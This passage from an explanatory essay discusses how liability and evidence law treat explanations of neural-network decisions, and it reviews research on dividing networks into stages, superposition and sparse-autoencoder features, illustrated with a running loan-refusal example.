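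Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so courts will not apply the new rules to a neural network for some time.

Under Article 9, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The technical file under the AI Act and any component analysis the manufacturer already has are obvious things to request. The directive's preamble extends the duty to documents that the manufacturer must compile from existing evidence, but this probably does not require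 a new investigation of the network.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the patient but helps her with presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

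If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The preamble gives the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty.

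As a result, the injured person has little need to commission a circuit analysis. Component evidence is more likely to come from the manufacturer, which may rebut any of the presumptions. It might argue, for example, that the network's dose would have been the same without the sensor reading that the patient blames. Whether that would be enough depends on the legal test of causation.

American federal courts have a separate filter for experts. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated expressly that the side calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony meets these conditions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that judges may consider:

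- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential rate of error?
- Are there standards that control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

Judges apply the list flexibly, and some state courts, including New York's, still rely mainly on general acceptance.

Suppose the loan analyst testifies that the repayment-risk stage caused the refusal. The interventions are testable, and researchers have published widely on them. The error rate is harder to establish. The stage's faithfulness score of 0.64 applies to one case and doesn't measure how often analysts who make such claims are wrong. Researchers can estimate that rate on small networks built to contain a known mechanism, but nobody knows whether it would be similar for a bank's network.

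The analyst would also struggle to answer the question about standards. Zero ablation and mean ablation gave different results for the applicant's income stability, and experts have no agreed rule for choosing between them.

A narrower statement would be much safer. The analyst could testify that with one missed payment instead of three, and everything else unchanged, the applicant's score would have been 0.6. An opposing expert can run the same calculation and get the same number. Testimony is easier to challenge the more it depends on a name such as "repayment risk".

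In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would apply the reliability tests to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

All these rules are less useful if the organisation that owes the explanation doesn't have the evidence. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that this is common in Europe, because an automated decision often comes from a chain of models, data sources and business rules controlled by different companies. A company's logs may record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings or thresholds.

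Suppose the lender bought its network from a supplier and refused the applicant in March. The supplier updated the weights in June, and she disputes the refusal in October. The lender's log contains her four inputs and the score of −0.6. If nobody kept the March weights, an analyst can only study the updated network. Even a perfectly faithful analysis of that network might be wrong about why the lender refused her.

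The AI Act deals with part of this problem. The July regulation requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and it adds fines for failing to do so. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. A lender that only deploys someone else's system is not a party to this agreement, so it gets the instructions for use and whatever else its own contract secures.

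SR 26-2 acknowledges the same difficulty in the United States. A supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but the agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. A bank can test a closed model's inputs and outputs, but it can't do activation patching without access to the activations.

An EU authority may be able to get more information than the lender. Under Article 75(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an authority whose investigation stalls because it can't get information about the general-purpose model underneath a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The lender has no equivalent right, although it must answer the applicant. Before it buys the system, the lender would do well to insist that someone keep every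 version of the weights and record which version and cut-off produced each decision.

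## What makes part of a network a functional stage

Even if the lender keeps every version of its weights, the analyst's report still depends on the claim that the network works in three stages. A faithfulness score can't establish whether that claim is true, because an arbitrary group of neurons can score well.

A functional stage is one or more components that perform one identifiable step of the computation. "Module" is a broader term for a group of components that does an identifiable job and that an analyst can largely separate from the rest of the network. For example, a part of a news classifier that recognises only sports stories would be a module, but it need not be a step towards another result.

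### Explaining by working parts

Philosophers of science developed an account of such claims mainly by studying biology. On this account, scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza quotes the philosopher Stuart Glennan, who says a mechanism produces a behaviour "by the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws".

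*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) applies the account to neural networks and describes three activities. Decomposition breaks a phenomenon into smaller functions. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers think they have learned. The loan analyst decomposed the decision into estimating stability, estimating risk and combining the two. She localised the estimates in neurons A and B but did not attempt recomposition.

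Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves. It spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights and constants. The team traced how simple edge detectors feed into line detectors and then into curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were only recognising particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the team's account, and it responded to curves much as the original did. This is unusually good evidence for the account, because a mistaken one would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector.

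Kästner and Crook argue that proper human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act needs this kind of understanding, although Article 14 itself doesn't require it.

### Five ways to divide a network

Researchers disagree about what the parts of a network are. The table compares five kinds of division.

| Division | What the analyst divides | How she finds the parts | What would show that she is wrong |
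|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | The sequence of layers | She deletes or reorders layers and tracks how the prediction forms | Layers from different stages can swap places without harm |
| Clusters of connections | Neurons, grouped by their wiring | She looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside | Removing a cluster damages unrelated tasks equally |
| Subsets of weights | Individual weights | She searches for a small set that can do a task alone | The network still does the task without the set |
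| Directions in activity | The joint activity of many neurons | She searches for directions that separate two functions | Removing a direction damages both functions, or neither |
| Parameter components | The weights, written as a sum of simpler sets of weights | She searches for a sum in which each input needs only a few terms | Removing a supposedly idle term changes the output |

Clusters are the easiest of these to find because the analyst needs only the weights. But a cluster is defined by how its neurons are connected, and it may have no identifiable function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, add that two tasks can use the same neuron but different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than carry signals for both.

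Directions are easiest to understand with two neurons. Suppose their activities are x and y, and the network uses x + y for one task and x − y for another. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. An analyst can instead replace the activities with (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2, which makes the sum zero and leaves the difference unchanged. The first task then fails and the second still works. The network therefore has two separate parts even though neither neuron is specialised.

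Parameter components can divide the weights of a single neuron. In the lender's network, the analyst could put neuron B's weight for missed payments in one component and its postcode weights in another. For an applicant with no missed payments, she could delete the first component without changing the score. This division separates the two reasons, missed payments and postcode, that the label "repayment risk" combines.

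### Conditions for a valid division

An analyst who calls a part responsible for a step should be able to show four things:

- **Specialisation.** The part performs this step and does little else.
- **Separability.** The part can perform the step when she neutralises the rest of the network, apart from whatever supplies its inputs and reads its output.
- **Reuse.** The same part performs the step wherever the step recurs.
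- **Selective damage.** Removing the part harms this function and spares the others.

The conditions are matters of degree, and a network can meet some of them without the others. Reuse is probably the least essential, since a network with two copies of a stage still has stages. But a finding about one copy may not hold for the other.

Csordás and colleagues tested small networks for specialisation and reuse. They trained each network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that could only keep or delete each weight. They optimised the mask to perform one chosen task well with few weights, so the surviving weights were the candidate module for that task.

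One network learned to add and to multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, which suggests some specialisation. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

To test reuse, the researchers gave networks two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs, and asked for both sums. The networks mostly learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. When the researchers deleted every weight that the first sum needed, a simple layered network's accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, but it still got 94% of the second sums right. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, got 2% of the first sums and 100% of the second sums right after the same test.

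The same method showed selective damage in image classifiers. After the researchers deleted the weights needed only for recognising aeroplanes, the network did much worse on aeroplanes and only slightly worse on other classes. It tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds.

In another experiment, a network had to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. The researchers trained masks on some of the commands and found that the weights the masks kept did badly on new combinations, even though these followed the same rules and the full network could handle them. The network had evidently learned separate weights for particular combinations. If a credit model does something similar, an analyst could find the stage that handles missed payments for salaried applicants and wrongly assume that it also handles them for self-employed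 applicants.

### Modules that no single neuron belongs to

Neuroscientists use a strict version of the selective damage test called double dissociation. Damage to one region must impair one function and spare another, and damage to a second region must do the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) used this test to compare neurons with directions.

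Researchers trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from cognitive science, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for a part of the network's activity that served each task, removed each part in turn, and measured how much accuracy fell. For a pair of tasks, removing each part should reduce accuracy on the task it served but not on the other. Their index is the smaller of the two intended falls minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative values counted as zero. A perfect double dissociation would score close to 1.

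| Way of choosing the parts | Networks with tanh neurons | Networks with softplus neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons sorted by how much they vary in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The output of a tanh neuron levels off at both ends, while softplus is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative totals with zero. Both kinds of network had parts that an analyst could damage separately, but an analyst who looked only at neurons would have found modules in the softplus networks and none in the tanh networks.

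Saha and colleagues checked whether their search was so flexible that it would find two modules in anything. They used ten networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned directions scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random directions with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for directions learned after shuffling the correct answers. For pairs of the cognitive tasks that share a computation, where the method should fail, the best score was 0.052.

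The motion and colour networks also show that a network can contain information along a direction without relying on that direction. The researchers could predict the strength of the motion fairly well from activity along a single direction, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. An analyst who found a direction that tracked applicants' ethnicity would need to check whether removing it changed the network's output before claiming that the network relied on it.

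This causal evidence comes from small recurrent networks. The abstract also reports ablations that separated content from style in vision models and grammar from meaning in language models, but the researchers tested those separations through retrieval, by checking whether inputs that lay close together along the chosen directions shared the expected property. They name behavioural tests as a next step, so it isn't known whether removing the "grammar" directions would damage a language model's grammar but not its handling of meaning.

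### Agreement near the cut-off

A division can look accurate because most cases are easy. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore concentrate on the inputs closest to the boundary between two answers, which in lending would be the applicants who only just passed or failed. The researchers divided each classifier into one component per class and took the 20% of inputs on which the original classifier's preference was narrowest. They counted the division as valid only if it met three conditions:

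- The recombined components disagree with the original classifier on at most 10% of these inputs.
- No two components overlap by more than 0.5, which is the number of units they share divided by the number in either.
- Each component is at least 30% smaller than the original.

A small version of the language model BERT met all three criteria when sorting texts into the 14 classes of the DBPedia dataset. The recombined components' predictions differed from the original model's on 5.2% of the difficult inputs, the largest overlap was 0.36, and every component was half the original model's size. On AG News, which has four classes, the rate of differing predictions was 21%, so the division failed. It also failed for both image classifiers. According to the abstract, language models largely preserve these boundaries, but this claim rests on one success in two tasks.

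The components overlap by up to 0.36, which also makes them only about as distinct as chance would, since two randomly chosen halves of a network have an expected overlap of about 0.33. The result shows that different halves of the model can each recognise a class, but this could reflect spare capacity as much as modules.

The overlap condition rules out an obvious way to cheat, which is to present near-copies of one network as separate components. A standard method of deleting unimportant weights produced 14 components that disagreed with the original network on only 1% of the difficult inputs, but their overlap was 0.99, meaning they were almost identical. A lender that reported only the agreement could present them as a successful division.

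Even a division that passes would not give the loan analyst the stages she is looking for. Each of Lee and colleagues' components runs from input to output and computes the answer to a question such as "is this text about a company?" The equivalents in a credit model would be one component for lending and one for refusing, and the division would not describe the steps inside either.

### Stages by depth

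Layers run in order, so depth is the most natural place to look for steps. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Interfering with the first layer severely damaged the predictions, while deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage.

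From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features of the text, and after about the halfway point the model turns these into candidate next words. The last layers sharpen the choice by suppressing unsuitable candidates. They cautioned that several stages can run at once, and that the pattern is an average over many tokens, so the processing of any particular token may differ.

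This robustness is hard to reconcile with describing a network as a series of steps. If swapping two neighbouring layers has little effect, their order can't matter much, whereas the order of steps in a procedure usually does. The most likely explanation is that a stage consists of many layers making small, similar adjustments.

Later work supports a rough order but not one agreed set of stages. *ShishuLM* (2025) describes a rival scheme in which the first 20% of layers mix information between tokens, the layers up to 85% compress it, and the rest refine the prediction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes stages of conceptualisation, reasoning and textualisation. A layer two thirds of the way through a model would be choosing candidate words in Lad and colleagues' account, compressing information in the scheme *ShishuLM* describes,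 and presumably reasoning in the 2026 paper's scheme.

These descriptions may be compatible, since each draws on different measurements. Other descriptions are harder to reconcile. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a proposal that early layers guess likely words and later layers use context to correct the guesses, but Lad and colleagues saw little progress towards a prediction in the first half of the network. The stages may also fall at different depths in different models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing often peaks in early layers but can also be high in the middle of Llama models.

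The best evidence that the rough order is real comes from *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), in which researchers trained a transformer on an artificial language whose statistics they controlled completely. The transformer came to represent the language's deepest hidden structure in its middle layers and used its second half to refine the prediction. Because the researchers had built the hidden structure, they didn't have to guess what the middle layers might represent.

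A deeper model doesn't seem to have more stages. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that a larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

The closest work to the loan example is on models for tabular data, which are used in finance and healthcare. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six such models and found stages that overlapped and were less pronounced than in language models. They also trained a model that runs a single layer repeatedly. It performed about as well as a six-layer model while using 20% as many parameters. An analyst could still describe early and late stages in the single-layer model, but these would be different passes through the same layer, not separate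 components.

### An analyst's convenience

Because a network can be divided in so many ways, a critic may say that the parts exist only in the analyst's description. The philosophical account partly supports this objection. Rabiza explains that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that practical interests determine where a description stops. For example, a car mechanic can stop at the brake pads, while a chemist would go on to describe what happens within them.

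Kästner and Crook reply to the related objection that networks can't be decomposed at all. They accept that functions may not line up with neurons or layers, but say that researchers can look for more distributed parts, and that experiments have to determine how far a given network can be decomposed. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubted that a map of a network's parts would help when the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous. Rabiza similarly replies that the map can use circuits and features as larger units.

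These replies count against the claim that every division is arbitrary. Although an analyst chooses which functions to look for, whether removing a part damages one function and spares the other depends on the network. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, most possible divisions failed. The replies are weaker when two divisions both pass, and the lender's network is small enough to show how easily that happens.

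### The three stages of the loan network

Neurons A and B do well on specialisation and separability because they share no inputs or weights. They also pass a double dissociation test on the score. If the analyst fixes neuron A at its average of 2.0, each missed payment still lowers the score by 0.6, but income and years at the address no longer affect it. If she fixes neuron B at 0.9, income and years at the address still affect the score, but missed payments don't.

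The result is less clear for decisions. Setting neuron A to zero lowers the approved applicant's score from 1.3 to −0.3, and the lender refuses the loan even though the applicant's repayment record is unchanged. The analyst would have to say whether a stage's function is its contribution to the score or its effect on who gets a loan.

These tests support the claim that neuron A handles income and years at the address, and that the other neuron handles missed payments and postcode. They don't support the name "income stability", since neuron A doesn't respond to how regular the pay is.

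The analyst cannot test for reuse, because the network assesses only one person, once. Csordás and colleagues' addition experiment suggests that if the lender retrained the network for joint loans, with four inputs for each partner, training might well produce two separate risk stages. The analyst would then have to examine both.

The combining stage fails the selective damage test because there is no score without it. Any step that everything else passes through would fail too, so ablation is a poor test of such steps. Substitution works better. In the earlier patching test, substituting the approved applicant's risk value raised the refused applicant's score by exactly as much as it lowered her risk, as it should if the stage subtracts risk.

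So the three stages pass most of the tests, under more modest names. But the score depends only on the difference A − B, and another analyst could report a single quantity, "net standing", which is −1.1 for the refused applicant and has to exceed −0.5. A third could ignore the neurons. Whenever neither neuron has a negative total, the whole network reduces to one line:

Score = 0.5 × income + 0.4 × years at address − 0.6 × missed payments − postcode value − 0.1

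An analyst can group these terms in any way. Years at the address and missed payments could be "track record", which is −1.4 for the refused applicant, and income and postcode could be "circumstances", which is 0.9. With the constant, these groups add up to exactly the applicant's score of −0.6, just as the original stages do.

Only applicants with a negative total can show that the original grouping is more than a convenience. The earlier test applicant, who earns 10,000 and has just moved, has a total of −0.1 in neuron A. A pay rise of 2,000 brings that total up to zero and adds nothing to the score, whereas the one-line formula predicts a gain of 0.1. Income and years at the address therefore do pass through a common stage for this person. Four separate contributions would be just as accurate for the refused applicant, and they would include the missed payments.

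## Components that carry several meanings

The loan network has only four inputs, and each one feeds a single neuron. A large network represents many more properties than it has neurons, and most of its neurons respond to several properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4's short descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%.

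### Three properties in two numbers

Polysemanticity has more than one cause. Bricken and colleagues show that it can reduce prediction error even with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose a text always has exactly one of four equally common properties, and each property predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds to one property only, the model gives the correct word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise splits the probability equally among three words, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two properties, the model always splits the probability equally between two words. The error is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

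The cause that researchers discuss most is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Suppose a layer of a new loan network has just two numbers in which to store three properties: an unusually high income, missed payments, and a postcode in one particular district. Each property has a strength of 1 when it is fully present and 0 when it is absent. The network gives each property a direction on a plane, and the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

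- Income: (1, 0)
- Missed payments: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Postcode: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an applicant by adding up the directions of the properties she has. A later layer reads a property back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the corresponding number in that property's direction and adding the results. For someone who has only the postcode property, the income reading is (−0.5 × 1) + (−0.87 × 0) = −0.5. This is the overlap between the two directions, and it is the same for any other pair.

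| Properties present | Stored numbers | Income reading | Missed payments reading | Postcode reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Postcode | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Income and postcode | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer replaces negative readings with zero, it gets the right answer when an applicant has one property, and identifies the right pair at half strength when the applicant has two. It cannot distinguish an applicant with all three properties from an applicant with none. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions for red, green and blue in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, and point out that two numbers identify a colour uniquely only if it contains at most two of the three.

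Superposition works best for features that are rarely present together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

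The sentence "this component assesses income" is only partly true of the first of the two stored numbers. That number rises by 1 when an applicant's income is unusually high, but it also falls by 0.5 if she moves to the district. A later layer that uses only this number can't distinguish a high earner in the district from someone elsewhere whose income feature is half as strong. Ablation doesn't isolate income either. Setting the first number to zero for an applicant with only the postcode feature reduces her postcode reading from 1 to 0.75, so an analyst would attribute to income an effect that comes partly from where she lives.

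Overlaps in real networks can be much smaller. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three directions on a plane but only about 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. One overlap that small hardly matters, but many can add up. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others. In a credit model, a rare feature would often concern a small group of applicants, and the interference would affect them most.

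### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder on the activity of the first. If x is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder computes:

Encoder: f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

Decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The W terms are weights, the b terms are constants, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list, f, which gives the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second part penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero on any one input. λ sets the balance between the two parts.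 A common variant, TopK, drops the second part and keeps only the k strongest features.

In the loan example, the encoder would turn the two stored numbers into three readings and replace the negative ones with zero. But the autoencoder has to learn the three directions from data. The set of learned directions is called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer with 512 neurons. A person or another language model usually labels each feature based on the inputs that activate it most.

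The loss does not reward the autoencoder for finding categories that people recognise or categories that the original network relies on. Researchers hope that making the autoencoder use few features at a time will produce both, and the features often do look sensible.

### Features that split and features that stay at zero

A larger dictionary often divides a feature into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A dictionary may also merge two properties that often occur together, so that it has a feature for "red triangle" but none for "red" or "triangle".

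Splitting a feature into narrower ones is harmless for many purposes, but it can change the order of reasons in an adverse action notice even when the network and the applicant stay the same. Suppose an applicant's postcode lowers his score by 0.7, and a missed rent payment and a missed phone bill each lower it by 0.6. In a small dictionary with one feature for missed payments, that feature accounts for 1.2 and comes first. In a larger one with separate features for rent and phone bills, each accounts for 0.6, so postcode comes first.

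Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a feature is correct when it activates with how many of the true cases it detects, was 0.81. But it stayed at zero on the word "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. A feature for "short" activated instead. That feature's direction contained only a small "starts with S" component, but it compensated by activating about five times as strongly as the general feature usually did. Ablating the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's answer about the first letter, but no significant effect if the "starts with S" component had first been removed from its direction.

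This happens because the loss penalizes active features. Every "short" starts with S, so an accurate dictionary would need two active features for that word. Folding the general feature into the specific one leaves only one active. Chanin and colleagues proved that this lowers the loss whenever one feature always implies another, and they found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. Their measure counts only clear cases, so it probably underestimates the problem.

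Suppose every customer of one payday lender in the training data had also missed payments. The dictionary could combine "missed payments" with a feature labelled "customer of this payday lender". If the bank's software printed the labels of the most active features, these customers would be told they were refused because of where they had borrowed. The explanation would not mention their missed payments, even if those had lowered the score.

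Some features also stop activating when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. When they enlarged a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 from 3,072 to 12,288 features and also raised k, the rate at which rare features (those active on between 0.5% and 5% of positions) stayed active fell from 65.0% to 58.5%. Common features still stayed active more than 95% of the time.

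Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features by 14.8 percentage points on average, while the size of the dictionary made little difference. Rare features usually score just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them below it. An extra training objective that keeps features' scores above those of their closest competing features recovered 8.83 points. The rate need not be perfect, because some features are supposed to track wording, but two applicants who explain the same missed payment in different words should not get different reasons.

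### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity only approximately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with a version rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The errors aren't purely random, which suggests that these dictionaries systematically miss some of what the model represents.

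The usual measure of accuracy can conceal this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some language models a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variation along one direction. Their autoencoders for the model Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. An inspector who saw only the first figure in a provider's technical documentation would reasonably conclude that almost nothing was missing. Delisle and Tan tried setting the dominant direction aside during training and adding it back afterwards, which reduced the error outside that direction by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

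A lender that uses a dictionary to identify its principal reasons for denying an applicant needs to know that no principal reason was in the part of the network's activity that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. It could start by running the network on the reconstructed activity and comparing the applicant's new score with the original. If the new score would have led to approval, the dictionary missed something decisive. Matching scores are reassuring but not conclusive, because errors can cancel out.

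### Another run, another dictionary

Training an autoencoder begins from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. Many of the others had sensible descriptions, so an analyst couldn't tell from the labels that they depended on the starting weights.

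More recent results are mixed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. The unstable features covered roughly the same region of the network's activity in each run, but each dictionary divided that region differently. This resembles the choice between "repayment risk" and "track record" in the loan network, where the same terms can be grouped in different ways.

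Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 most important features, those whose removal most increased the model's error. In GPT-2, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is consistent with the previous result, because importance and stability had a weak positive correlation across the whole dictionary, and only the most important features departed from that pattern. However, a lender would look for principal reasons among those features.

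The problem can be partly fixed. When Delisle and Tan set the dominant direction aside, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The rate for whole dictionaries remained between 44% and 68%. A lender should therefore train several dictionaries and discard any reason that appears in only one. This would cost little compared with a lawsuit.

### How far to trust a label

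Even a stable feature can have a vague label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that people had labelled by hand, using only 235 different labels. One label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. Someone who reads that label can't tell which of the 101 the analyst means, or how they differ. In a credit model, a label like "financial difficulty" could easily cover many different features in the same way.

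Automatic scores for labels are a weak safeguard. Researchers typically compute them by checking whether a description predicts which texts activate the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The features mostly failed to recur, but their descriptions could still get high scores. A high score shows that the description fits the feature's activations, but it is little evidence that the network uses the feature.

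A better test takes the cases that truly have the property and measures how many of them the feature catches. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this on artificial data with 16,384 known features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) approximates it for real language models by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. It shows that some features are easy to interpret but miss many of the new texts. A lender could test a "missed payments" feature directly because it has records of who missed payments, but it has no such records for a pattern that nobody had thought of before the autoencoder found it.

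### Useful without being unique

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of these findings. Paulo and Belrose themselves conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

The best evidence for this reply in finance is *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 7,278 of the 131,072 features in a dictionary for a Gemma model to 46 economic topics. When they strengthened the features for derivatives, the model answered a neutral request for financial concepts with words such as "option" and "straddle". They also used the features to predict stock returns from news. The resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for one based on the model's ordinary activity.

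An investor who wants better predictions need not care whether another dictionary of features would have worked as well. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists practical usefulness among the virtues of a good explanation, along with others such as accuracy and consistency. A refused applicant needs accuracy most. Features that are right on average can be enough for the investor's portfolio to succeed, but the one letter explaining her refusal may still be wrong.

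Usefulness is a stronger argument when the feature is only a clue, as the feature for cash withdrawals before payday might be. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. Another run might have found different concepts, but that matters little here because the lender's letter would be based on a test of the transactions, not on the autoencoder's dictionary.

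### When a label becomes a reason

A lender that labels a feature "missed payments" is making a claim about every case in which it uses that label. *SAEBench* (2025) illustrates absorption with a "starts with S" feature that activates on 95% of the right words and misses an arbitrary 5%. That might be acceptable in a research tool. But if missed payments were a principal reason for 100,000 refusals and the lender's feature missed the same share, 5,000 people could receive a notice without that reason. Regulation B and the GDPR both concern the individual decision, so correct notices for the other 95,000 people would not help the lender.

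The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Absorption happens where a more specific feature takes over, so it can affect everyone with that specific property, such as the customers of one payday lender or recent immigrants with a particular kind of bank account. If the group is small, these errors would barely change an overall accuracy figure.

Overlap and absorption can also hide a stand-in for a protected trait. If most people in the example's district belong to one ethnic group, the component labelled "income" is lower on average for members of that group than for others with the same income. A supervisor who reads the labels will find income and missed payments but nothing about ethnicity. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the trait, and ablating a feature with the right label could miss an effect that has moved to another feature. This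 matters most where the law allows claims based on unequal results.

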